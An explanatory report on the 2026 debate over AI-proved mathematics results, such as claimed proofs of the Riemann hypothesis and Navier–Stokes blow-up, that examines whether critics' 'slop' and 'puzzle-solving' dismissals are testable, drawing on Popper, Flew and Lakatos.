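# Can Dismissals of AI Mathematics as "Slop" or "Puzzle-Solving" Be Tested?

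## What has AI proved in mathematics, and what is the dispute about?

AI systems began to solve research problems in mathematics in 2025. During 2026 they settled several of the best-known open questions, among them the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. Mathematicians disagree about what these results are worth. Some call them the largest advance they have ever seen. Others give them little or no weight, for reasons that range from errors and unreadable text to the view that solving problems was never the point of mathematics. In this report, a dismissal is any claim that an AI result deserves little or no weight, whatever the reason given.

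### Conjectures, proofs and the programs involved

A conjecture is a precise mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or refuted, usually one that mathematicians have some reason to believe. Suppose someone conjectures that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The formula gives a prime in the first forty cases, from n = 0 to n = 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A single counterexample like this disproves a statement about all whole numbers, but no run of successful cases, however long, can prove one. Mathematicians therefore still treated the Riemann hypothesis as open after computers had confirmed it in its first 12 trillion cases (the figure is from the mathematician Pagel's 2026 paper *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*).

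A proof covers every case at once. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) repeats the strict definition that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements that ends with the theorem. Each statement either belongs to a fixed set of axioms (starting points that everyone accepts in advance) or follows from two earlier statements: if the list contains A and "if A then B", the next line may be B.

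Almost nobody writes proofs this way. De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that journal proofs are arguments in ordinary language that skip routine steps, rely on what experts already know and fairly often contain small mistakes. The standard defence is that someone could, in principle, expand a good journal proof into the strict kind.

A proof assistant is a program that checks the expanded version. The most popular one is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. A user writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, with every term defined, and the computer checks each step. Lean checks only the logic, so a person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Lean proofs are long and pedantic, quite unlike the papers that mathematicians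 write for one another.

The proofs in dispute come from large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train such a model on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further on tasks such as solving problems. In 2025, using one for research took patience. Ernest Ryu, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, spent about 12 hours over three days with ChatGPT on a 42-year-old question about an optimisation method. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, the model kept producing wrong proofs that contained useful steps. Ryu fed the correct steps back to it and had a proof of a simplified version by the end of the three days. The full result took a few more days. By late 2026, companies were running many copies of a model together as "agents". According to Pagel, the agents agree on a plan,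 divide the problem into smaller statements and try to prove each one, while supervising agents track which attempts are making progress and drop the rest.

### The results, July 2025 to December 2026

The run of results began in July 2025, when models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for pre-university students. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google's score in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI's model had the same score, 35 points out of 42, and that both models solved the first five problems and missed the sixth. But Olympiad problems have known answers, and few people took the medals as proof that AI could do research.

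Over the following winter, AI systems moved on to the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Storyboard18 reported that by January 2026 the keepers of the online archive had changed several entries from "open" to "solved", crediting AI for many of them. AI had solved some of these alone and helped with others by finding relevant earlier work. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes how, that spring, an amateur named Liam Price got a solution to one of the problems by pasting it into GPT-5.4 Pro with no other information.

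On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced a much bigger result. In 1946 Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that no arrangement has many more such pairs than a suitable square grid. An OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements that do. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* called it the first AI proof that the field's top journal would probably have published if humans had done it alone.

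In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Fable to produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture was that if a map built from polynomials is reversible near every point, then a second polynomial map reverses it everywhere. Terence Tao, one of the most prominent living mathematicians, wrote that month in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

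In August, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten results, each with a Lean proof, produced at a total computing cost of roughly $2,000. The best known is the construction of a non-sofic group. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, like the ways of shuffling a deck of cards. It is sofic if shuffles of finite decks can imitate it as closely as one likes, and until August nobody knew whether every group was sofic. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal (the most prestigious prize in mathematics) in 1998, ranked this among the most important unsolved questions in group theory, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. How much the construction owes to earlier human work is disputed.

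On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe moving fluids, and the proof shows that under a smooth outside force their solutions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 025* that the effort used 10,000 agents over 88 hours, and that OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster immediately began arguing over credit. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved blow-up with no outside force.

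On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. One manuscript proves the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, as saying that a human who had done this would have earned "an instant Fields Medal".

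Then, on 20 November, Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had produced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the plainest version of the hypothesis, which is that the number of primes between 1 and n is very close to what one would get if each whole number x above 1 had an independent chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime. The proof is more than 17 million lines of Lean, and no human has read it.

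Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem in computer science. The statement compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The determinant needs relatively few additions and multiplications. The permanent has the same formula with every minus sign turned into a plus, and the proofs show that the number of operations it needs grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in a November post titled *VP ≠ VNP*, called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far.

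In the latest result, from 4 December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, spaces that can be matched with the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean has accepted a proof of the central theorem, that one such sphere exists. OpenAI gave two proofs. One follows a programme that Morrison helped develop as a research mathematician (*The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, 2026). That proof has no Lean version yet, and Morrison has invited others to help write one.

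With Claude's help, Pagel used Wikipedia's list of unsolved mathematics problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. From 2015 to 2025, about three a year were solved, none with AI. In 2026, 13 were solved, all with AI. The count is rough because it depends on which problems Wikipedia's editors consider famous, and it includes one candidate theory from physics. But the increase, along with the change in AI's share from none to all, is too large for such choices to account for.

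### "Slop" and "only puzzle-solving"

Two dismissals recur. The first is that the output is slop, a term of abuse for machine-made text. The journalist Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians*, wrote of "the onslaught of AI math slop" after OpenAI's chief executive said the releases would continue. Academics have made the same complaint in more careful terms. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the October release industrial pollution and argue that dense proofs that nobody has absorbed use up the attention mathematicians need to tell good work from bad. "Slop" can refer to quite different faults, from false proofs to missing credit.

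The second dismissal is that AI is only solving puzzles, even though its proofs may be right. On this view, AI answers questions that people have already posed, while the real work lies in finding the questions and building the theories around them. Nicholas Williams made the point mildly in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of signed responses to the October release, writing that "mathematicians do more than just solve open problems from the literature". Williams did not dismiss the results, and added that the ability to solve problems no longer sets mathematicians apart. Noam Brown, who works at OpenAI, also conceded after the August results that the company's model was not building new branches of mathematics, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. The observation becomes a dismissal when someone concludes from it that the solved problems count for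 little.

Much of the anger of 2026 is about how AI companies behave. More than 3,000 mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration, an open letter on AI and mathematics published in June, and 25 Fields medallists signed their own declaration in September against the way AI companies treat mathematics as a benchmark. Henry Wilton, in the Proofs and Prompts collection, accused OpenAI of washing away the community's structures for financial gain, and in the same message listed the solved problems that Wilton cares a lot about. Most of these objections assume that the theorems matter, since there would be little reason to fight over credit for a worthless result.

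Some of the people who dismiss the results say what would count as evidence against their view. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, an essay on Schneier on Security, says that AI has yet to develop a substantial new conceptual framework in order to solve a problem. People could argue over what is substantial, but they can look for a case. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a proof must be something human beings can understand and share, so an AI proof that mathematicians came to grasp and teach would meet their objection. DeMillo and Lipton also suggest a test, perhaps without meaning to. On their account, a theorem earns belief once people have read it, criticised it, generalised it and absorbed it into their work, and in a few years anyone will be able to see whether that has happened to the October results.

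Others give no answer. Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist who found almost all the major open problems of the field on OpenAI's October list, noticed that colleagues in other areas still claimed the problems solved in their own areas were not so important. Wu does not report any of them naming a problem that would have been important enough. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) makes the more considered argument that theorems and proofs were always the residue of mathematical work and that its real product is human understanding. If that is right, a machine could prove every open conjecture without weakening the argument, because each new theorem would only be more residue. People can have good reasons to hold this view of what mathematics is for, but no prediction about what AI will prove next follows from it.

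The same question applies to promoters of AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended the releases in October on the grounds that "the world deserves to understand how the universe works". No withdrawn paper or failed proof could count against that claim either.

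## What do critics mean when they call AI mathematics slop?

Critics who call a proof slop may mean that it is wrong, that nobody can read it, or that its ideas are old. They may also mean that the theorem was not worth proving, that a company ignored the people whose work it used, or only that a machine wrote the text. Some of these complaints are capability claims, about what AI systems can or cannot do. One example is "No model can write a proof that an expert can follow," which a single counterexample would refute. Others are value claims, about what mathematics is for or what deserves credit. A person can go on believing that "a proof that nobody follows is not worth having" however well models write.

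### Six complaints

The charge of error is the easiest to check. In the University of Washington's *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, researchers who use AI tools estimate that the tools' proofs are correct perhaps three-quarters of the time. They say an expert who spots a mistake can often get the model to repair it, but the error rate is high enough to produce some "AI research slop", work that looks polished but is faulty. DeMillo and Lipton bring the same charge against OpenAI's October release, noting that the company withdrew and revised several manuscripts soon afterwards because of errors. Several failures among 722 manuscripts show that the process is fallible, but measuring the error rate would require checking a sample of them.

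Other critics accept that a proof is right but object that no one can read it. In an April 2025 talk, *Proofs and the tools they use*, Macbeth (2025) worried that mathematicians might soon have systems that prove lemmas at the push of a button, but with terrible proofs. On 4 February 2026, Yang and Buzzard (2026) argued about this in the Lean users' chat forum, in a thread on "sloplib" (a play on Mathlib, the main library of Lean proofs). Andrew Yang asked what value a proof without gaps has if it is unreadable and impossible to maintain. Kevin Buzzard replied that such proofs were a step towards AI proving new theorems, and that some human papers with great theorems are terribly written too.

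David Bessis, a former research mathematician who now writes about the subject, used "AI slop" for the way some companies translate ordinary proofs into Lean, according to Physics World. Even Alpöge used the word, for a written-out version of the Riemann proof, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. But the general claim that AI cannot write readable mathematics is already false. The solution that Liam Price got from GPT-5.4 Pro in the spring takes less than a page, and Jared Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, called it a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant arguments. Price's example does not answer critics who object only that unreadable proofs are worthless.

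The complaint about old ideas appeared in June 2026 in the IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, a notice from a British mathematical society that raised the question of how anyone can tell a truly new AI proof from a clever reformulation of existing work. A November 2026 study, *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, compared AI proofs with human ones and found that the more complex a proposition is, the more likely the AI's proof is to differ from the human one. This is evidence against plain copying, but weaker evidence of originality. The study suggests that the AI, in this experiment, treated every result it could cite as equally eligible, regardless of importance. If so, a proof could look quite unlike a human's and still consist entirely of known parts.

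A correct, readable and new proof may still answer a question that few people wanted answered. In June 2026, Scientific American raised the possibility that technology companies will pick questions that show off their models but have little impact in mathematics. Importance is a judgement, but mathematicians publish lists of the problems they care about, so a critic can check whether a problem was on one before a machine solved it.

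The complaint about credit and harm is more about people's conduct than the proofs, and it would stand even if every line of the code were perfect. Hariharan and colleagues had worked for two years on a Lean translation of Maryna Viazovska's celebrated proof about how densely spheres can be packed when the company Math, Inc. finished the job with its AI system. Scientific American reports that the original team had set aside part of the work for a student's undergraduate thesis, and that the company later admitted it had not fully considered the consequences.

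*The AI dissenter viewpoint*, an August 2026 essay, calls on mathematicians to stop asking models to prove new theorems. It uses "slop mathematics" to mean work that people rush out without refining or understanding. It also predicts that early-career mathematicians will leave the field en masse within five years, which can be checked in 2031.

Finally, some people object to machine authorship itself. In a statement that the University of Edinburgh published when the Leiden Declaration came out, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze compared mathematical ideas to children, whom he would not want AI to educate, and said he generally avoids AI-generated text. He presents this as a personal preference. In August, Guo's *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026) proposed scoring a paper as a human contribution by subtracting everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, including parts that a person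 did by hand. A paper written wholly by AI then scores zero, however deep its theorem, and human papers lose points each time the tools improve. Guo offers the rule only for judging human contributions, and would hold all work to the same standard of correctness.

The table gives the kind of claim behind each complaint and an observation that would count against it.

| "Slop" means | Example | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
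|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | DeMillo and Lipton on withdrawn manuscripts, November 2026 | Capability | Outside experts check a random sample and find errors no more often than in published human papers |
| Unreadable | Yang and Buzzard on "sloplib", February 2026 | Capability, if it means that AI cannot write clearly; value, if it means that an unreadable proof is worthless | Specialists with no part in the work explain the proof from the text alone (this bears only on the capability claim) |
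| Unoriginal | IMA on reformulated work, June 2026 | Capability | Experts search the earlier literature and do not find the key idea |
| Unimportant | Scientific American on showcase questions, June 2026 | Value, with a factual side | Specialists had called the problem important before AI solved it |
| Uncredited or harmful | *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, August 2026 | A factual claim about people and companies, plus a value claim about how they should behave | The manuscript cites the work it relies on; young mathematicians stay in the field |
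| Machine-made | Guo's scoring rule, August 2026 | True or false by definition | Only the discovery that a person did the work |

If "slop" means "made by a machine", then AI mathematics is slop by definition, and nobody needs to read a manuscript to check. But the word is also an insult, and a critic has to justify the insult with one of the other complaints. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who uses the models a good deal, sees no good reason to let a machine prove Lemma 3.2 of a paper but forbid it to prove Theorem A.

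*The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) gives a better argument for caring who wrote a proof. Hadari and Koberda describe how, in late September, one of them gave a journal a quick opinion on a paper by a prominent author and came to suspect that AI had generated all of it. A note disclosed some help from AI, so there was no deception, and the reader's unease was not about plagiarism or mistakes.

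To find the source of the unease, Hadari and Koberda imagine two identical papers, one by a person working without AI and one by a machine. A student could learn the same things from either, but a reader can draw different inferences about the author. A mathematical paper used to be good evidence that somebody had understood something, and now it is weaker evidence. On this account, machine origin is a reason to ask whether the author understands the argument, which an editor could often check by having the author explain it at a blackboard.

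### The view that mathematics is for understanding

Several of these complaints rest on a view much older than language models, which the American geometer William Thurston set out in his 1994 essay "On proof and progress in mathematics". Thurston argued that mathematics progresses when human understanding of it grows, and rejected the picture of mathematicians as people who turn out definitions, theorems and proofs. *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs* (Ng, 2026) proposes that the profession act on this view by redefining a mathematician as someone who works on how humans understand mathematics, and by giving credit accordingly.

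The April essay *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) takes its motto from Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis argues from personal experience. One of the two results Bessis is proudest of, Theorem 0.5 in an old preprint, was easy to state and takes only a few pages to prove once the definitions are in place. The hard part was sensing that something like it ought to be true and finding a framework in which it became easy to express.

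Bessis never submitted that preprint to a journal, but one of its definitions later became the "magic ingredient" in Bessis's solution of a well-known conjecture, and that solution made Bessis's reputation. Bessis says that under the profession's unwritten code, definitions earn no credit, explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems. AI can now succeed by these standards without doing the work that Bessis thinks matters, which is why the essay is subtitled "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it".

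The story supports Bessis's view of where the difficulty lay, and it gives theorems a larger role than the motto does. Other mathematicians adopted the definitions, which appear in a 700-page book, but the definitions also passed a severe test of their value when they were applied to the conjecture.

De Toffoli and Duede hold that people must be able to understand and share a proof, because it then gives them "non-testimonial" reasons to believe the theorem, meaning reasons that do not depend on anyone's word. In principle, a reader can check every step alone. Most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis cannot do this, so they are trusting a program and the people who vouch for it. De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians already trust one another's results outside their own areas. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, takes this point further in Proofs and Prompts'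 *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages spread over decades, more than any one person can fully absorb, so mathematicians were already accepting some theorems largely on trust. The Riemann proof is a more extreme case because nobody has understood even its separate parts.

Two declarations gave the view official form. The first, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), is dated 2 June and has been endorsed by the International Mathematical Union. Harris (2026), one of its drafters, wrote in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that the primary goal of mathematics is to expand human understanding. The declaration is more even-handed, valuing proof for certainty as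 well as understanding. It lists several threats to the field: models produce plausible arguments that may be wrong and return other people's ideas without citing them, companies announce results by press release, and research may drift towards questions machines can handle. People can check these claims about what is happening, but the recommendation that credit and responsibility should "belong to humans" is a value claim.

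Tao (2026) published the declaration of the 25 Fields medallists on 11 September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists grant that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", but they object that solving problems was always "only a tool and proxy" for insight. Whoever solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, which other mathematicians would then spend years discussing and simplifying until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists fear that if machines produce true-or-false answers faster than people can do this work, solved problems will no longer be a sign of insight and new ideas may have less chance to develop. Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, similarly argues that as correct proofs become very easy to produce, a community's shared understanding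 of why a result matters and how to take it further remains scarce.

No further proof can refute this position, for the same reason that none could refute Collas's view of theorems as residue. A mathematician who thinks the goal is understanding and one who thinks it is a growing stock of true theorems can agree in every detail about which conjectures AI will settle in the next five years, and still disagree about how much that is worth. Since both expect the same events, those events cannot be evidence for one view over the other. The medallists were not predicting that AI would fail, so its proof of the Riemann hypothesis ten weeks later did not contradict them.

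People can still argue against a value claim, for instance by asking whether its holders live by it. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich whose reply Proofs and Prompts printed beside Nguyen's, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that departments have long counted papers and citations. He finds it strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. He also asks why anyone should assume that AI will become superb at proving theorems but stay poor at explaining them. That question is about capability, and it matters because AI would be doing well by Thurston's standard if people came to learn mathematics from its explanations.

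### From "this is not what we value" to "the machine cannot do it"

The position becomes misleading when someone treats it as a finding about machines, which often happens through the word "proof". De Toffoli and Duede begin their article by saying that AI is proving many important conjectures. But the headline puts "proof" in quotation marks, and the magazine's summary credits them with "a radical new definition" of the word, one that the AI proofs do not meet. Someone who sees only the headline could easily conclude that the Riemann proof has a gap. It has none, and De Toffoli and Duede base their case on what a proof ought to do for people.

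DeMillo and Lipton go further. They start from the value claim that proofs matter because people learn from them and reuse their ideas. They conclude that an unreadable machine proof "fails to function as a proof at all", which is true if a proof is by definition something people learn from. They also write that if a graduate student cannot get a new way of thinking out of an OpenAI manuscript, its usefulness is "effectively zero". Somebody could test that condition by giving the manuscripts to graduate students. But they also state unconditionally that a model's output is a "dense, unreadable maze" and contains no conceptual tools. That is a capability claim about hundreds of different texts, and a general view of what proofs are for cannot establish it.

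One of DeMillo and Lipton's capability claims was tested within days. They argue that mathematicians keep refining their definitions, so formal provers "will always report *FAILED*" on the formal version of a truly interesting theorem. Their paper is dated 18 November 2026. Two days later, Alpöge released the Riemann proof in Lean. The next day, as Hadari and Koberda recount, the organisation behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative certified that it proved the hypothesis in its standard form, which is exactly where DeMillo and Lipton expected formal proofs to fail. Few mathematicians would accept the defence that the Riemann hypothesis is not truly interesting. The result does not challenge their view that a proof should teach people something, and 17 million lines of unread code are a fair example of what worries them.

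Some of AI's firmest opponents see the danger in this slide. *The AI dissenter viewpoint* considers the defence that models are good only at things that were "never really the essence of math", such as solving problems or finding counterexamples. It finds this "unconvincing" and asks what happens when the models can do the essential part too. It does name one task that AI can never take over, the human digestion of proofs, which means explaining and reorganising a proof until people see why it works. But it acknowledges that this holds "definitionally". Its case against using AI rests on harm to mathematicians and to society, so it does not depend on the models being bad at anything.

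Supporters of AI make the reverse mistake when they answer a claim about value with a forecast. Nguyen writes that the objections "will not age well", but the medallists' central claim is about value, so later events can't contradict it. Nguyen's better argument is also about value. Nguyen agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but adds that if discovering truths is also worthwhile whether or not we understand them, we should welcome machines that find and confirm them.

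### The case for knowing the answer

*AI and Mathematics* (Juhász, 2026) develops this reply most fully. Juhász, a professor at Oxford, was answering colleagues who want to keep certain problems away from AI, or ban it from mathematical research, because they think the point of mathematics is for people to understand it slowly and for themselves. Juhász writes that this must sound strange to an outsider, since surely the aim is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, and the researcher's satisfaction in the process is a side benefit.

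Juhász asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could find a cure with AI in a few weeks but refuse because they think what really matters is the understanding they gain from running experiments. Mathematicians who want to exclude AI then face a dilemma. If solving their problems has no value for the public, it is hard to explain why the public should pay for the work. If it does have value, excluding a faster way to solve them works against the public good. Juhász believes the problems are important, and compares those who would keep AI out to a coachman who sees the first cars and decides that the real purpose of travel was always the scenery.

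The cancer comparison is strongest where an answer is useful by itself. A drug works whether or not the patient's doctor knows why, but most theorems have to be understood before they are useful. Juhász mentions three areas of mathematics used in cancer research, but somebody had to understand the mathematics to apply it. Juhász partly allows for this by speaking of AI proofs that people can read and check, which others can then study and extend. The argument therefore applies much better to Price's one-page solution than to the Riemann proof.

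*The AI dissenter viewpoint* also responds to the point about public money. It argues that the public cares little for new theorems and benefits mainly from having a community of mathematicians who teach calculus to scientists and engineers and train graduate students. If so, an AI that proved theorems cheaply but drove people out of the field would leave the public worse off. Whether the public would end up worse off depends on how many people leave and who teaches in their place.

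These two aims conflict less than the tone of the argument suggests. The Fields medallists do not ask for a ban, and say that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine study. Juhász wants people to go on understanding mathematics. In a reply to *The fall of the theorem economy*, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong distinguishes three things worth having: knowing the answer, understanding it, and building better ways to find and understand answers. Knowing the answer can help with the other two, since it is easier to look for an enlightening proof when you are sure the result is true.

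Juhász also noticed a recent change in what mathematicians say they value. For a long time most of them prized solving problems, above all old and famous ones, and many treated theory-building (the creation of new concepts and frameworks) as a means to that end. Now that AI solves such problems, some say that the problems were only proxies for theories, and that AI is not yet good at building theories. "However, even that might soon change," Juhász writes. If it does, critics could still hold that theories matter more than solved problems, but they could no longer dismiss AI mathematics on the grounds that AI can't build theories.

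## When can no evidence count against a dismissal?

Suppose a critic used to say that AI could not solve hard problems, and now says that solving problems was never the point. The critic may have learned something or may be dodging the evidence. Twentieth-century philosophers developed most of the tools for telling the difference in debates about psychoanalysis, God and the geometry of solids.

### What a claim rules out

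The philosopher Karl Popper began considering this question as a student in Vienna in 1919. In *Science*, a printed Cambridge lecture, Popper (1962) recalls describing a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained it at once by his theory of inferiority feelings, without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that the new case had presumably made it thousand-and-one-fold.

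Popper was bothered by how easily Adler's theory fitted every case. It could explain both a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and a man who gives his life trying to save one. According to the theory, both men felt inferior, and the first needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime, while the second needed to prove that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that the theory would fail to explain. He decided that this was a weakness, though the theory's admirers thought it was a great strength, because a theory that would have fitted anything gains no support from fitting what actually happened.

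Einstein's theory of gravity implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars near the sun should look slightly out of place in photographs taken during an eclipse. Photographs without the shift would have refuted the theory. Popper concluded that a claim is scientific only if some conceivable observation would conflict with it, and that a claim is better the more observations it rules out.

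Popper did not think that unfalsifiable ideas were worthless. He thought Freud and Adler had seen some important things, but could not cite their clinical cases as evidence because no case could have counted against their theories. He also separated theories that were never testable from theories whose defenders had made them untestable. Marx's theory of history made predictions about the coming revolution which, according to Popper, turned out to be false. Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper called this a "conventionalist twist". In a passage from his earlier book *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, quoted in *Popper vs Conventionalism* (2017), he mentions two ways of doing it. One is to add an ad hoc hypothesis, an assumption made only to save the theory. The other is to change the definitions of the words.

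In 1950 the English philosopher Antony Flew applied a similar test to religious belief. His paper *Theology & Falsification* tells of two explorers who find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One says that a gardener must tend it. They keep watch and see nobody, so the believer suggests that the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but the wire never moves and the dogs never bark. The believer then says that the gardener is also intangible, silent and without scent. The sceptic asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

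Flew argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite. If we are unsure what people are asserting, we can ask what they would accept as counting against it. If they would accept nothing, they have asserted nothing. Flew called qualifying a claim until nothing could count against it "death by a thousand qualifications". A claim can still assert something after a few qualifications. H. G. Wells's invisible man, for example, could not be seen, but he was a man in every other way, and bloodhounds could have found him.

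Suppose a critic says that AI cannot do real mathematics. After the olympiad medals, the critic says that real mathematics means research. After the first research results, the critic says it means famous problems, and after the famous counterexamples, that it means proofs. Each version still rules something out, so it can be tested. The claim is empty only if the critic would keep adding qualifications whatever AI did, which is hard to know from one exchange. It is more useful to ask Flew's question, what would count as a disproof, because the critic can answer it today.

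The philosopher R. M. Hare, who gave the first reply to Flew, suggested that religious utterances express a "blik", something like a general attitude to the world, rather than state facts. Many value claims about mathematics are closer to this than to the invisible gardener. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, holds that answers can be useful but are not the goal or primary value of academic mathematics.

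However, Cohn gives a factual reason for caring about understanding. Cohn argues that thousands of years of history show that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack the crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to ask. This argument would lose some support if engineers regularly got what they needed from AI proofs that nobody could explain, though a person could still value understanding for its own sake.

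### How to save a theorem by changing a word

Mathematicians have long rescued claims by redefining terms. The philosopher Imre Lakatos turned part of this history into a classroom dialogue in *Proofs and Refutations (I)* (1963), with the real history in the footnotes. He had presented the work in Popper's seminar. The class discusses a formula for polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. The formula is V − E + F = 2, where V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces. For a cube, this gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

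A pupil called Alpha offers a counterexample, a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so the formula gives 4. Another pupil, Delta, replies that this is a monster and not a polyhedron, because a polyhedron is a surface and Alpha has shown two of them, one inside the other. Alpha then joins two pyramids along an edge to make a single surface for which the formula gives 3. Delta replies that exactly two faces must meet at every edge of a genuine polyhedron. When Alpha produces a solid picture frame, which meets all the definitions so far and gives 0, Delta adds another clause to exclude it.

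Alpha asks why Delta does not simply define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. No counterexample to the formula would then be possible, and there would be nothing left to investigate. The Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli reasoned in much the same way in 1852, when he rejected a star-shaped solid as not a genuine polyhedron because it did not satisfy the formula.

The teacher calls Delta's method monster-barring and complains that its redefinitions are "always ad hoc". To get around this, the teacher proposes putting the rival definitions side by side and looking for a counterexample that even the strictest of them would allow. Alpha's perfect definition has to be left out, because nothing could be a counterexample to it.

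But changing a definition can also be a discovery. As *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out, the formula turned out to pick out a class of polyhedra worth naming, those that could be deformed into a sphere if they were made of rubber. A picture frame can't be, because it has a hole through it. Once mathematicians understood this, they could predict the result for cases nobody had raised as objections, such as a frame with two holes, which gives −2. The new concept also explained why the original frame gave 0, whereas Delta's clauses had only excluded such monsters.

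Lakatos later built a theory of science on the same contrast. In this theory, as Boudry (2011) describes it in *Here be Dragons*, a research programme surrounds its "hard core" of claims with a "protective belt" of other assumptions. Scientists can legitimately adjust the belt when a prediction fails. The programme progresses when these revisions predict something new, and degenerates when they only protect the core from refutation.

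### When it is reasonable to revise

The need for a protective belt follows from the Duhem–Quine thesis, named after the French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. Quine. Every prediction depends on other assumptions as well as the hypothesis being tested. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone is not enough to determine which.

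In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws seemed to require. Some of them kept the laws and questioned the assumption that they already knew about every planet, then calculated where an unknown one would have to be. Observers pointed a telescope there in 1846 and found Neptune. The revision saved Newton's theory, but it also gave observers a specific place to look, where they might have found no planet.

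A critic of AI can be in a similar position. Suppose the critic thinks that AI can only recombine known methods and that a certain conjecture needs a new one. These beliefs imply that AI will not prove the conjecture. If AI does prove it, the critic may reasonably keep the first belief and conclude that the conjecture didn't need a new method after all. This revision can also be tested, because it implies that specialists who read the proof should find only familiar methods in it. If they find a new one, the critic has no good way left to defend the first belief.

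Popper accepted that one cannot ban every such rescue. In a passage that Ondráček (2021) quotes, Popper wrote that every theory can be "immunized" (a word he borrowed from the philosopher Hans Albert) against criticism, and concluded that we must therefore exclude "at least some immunizations".

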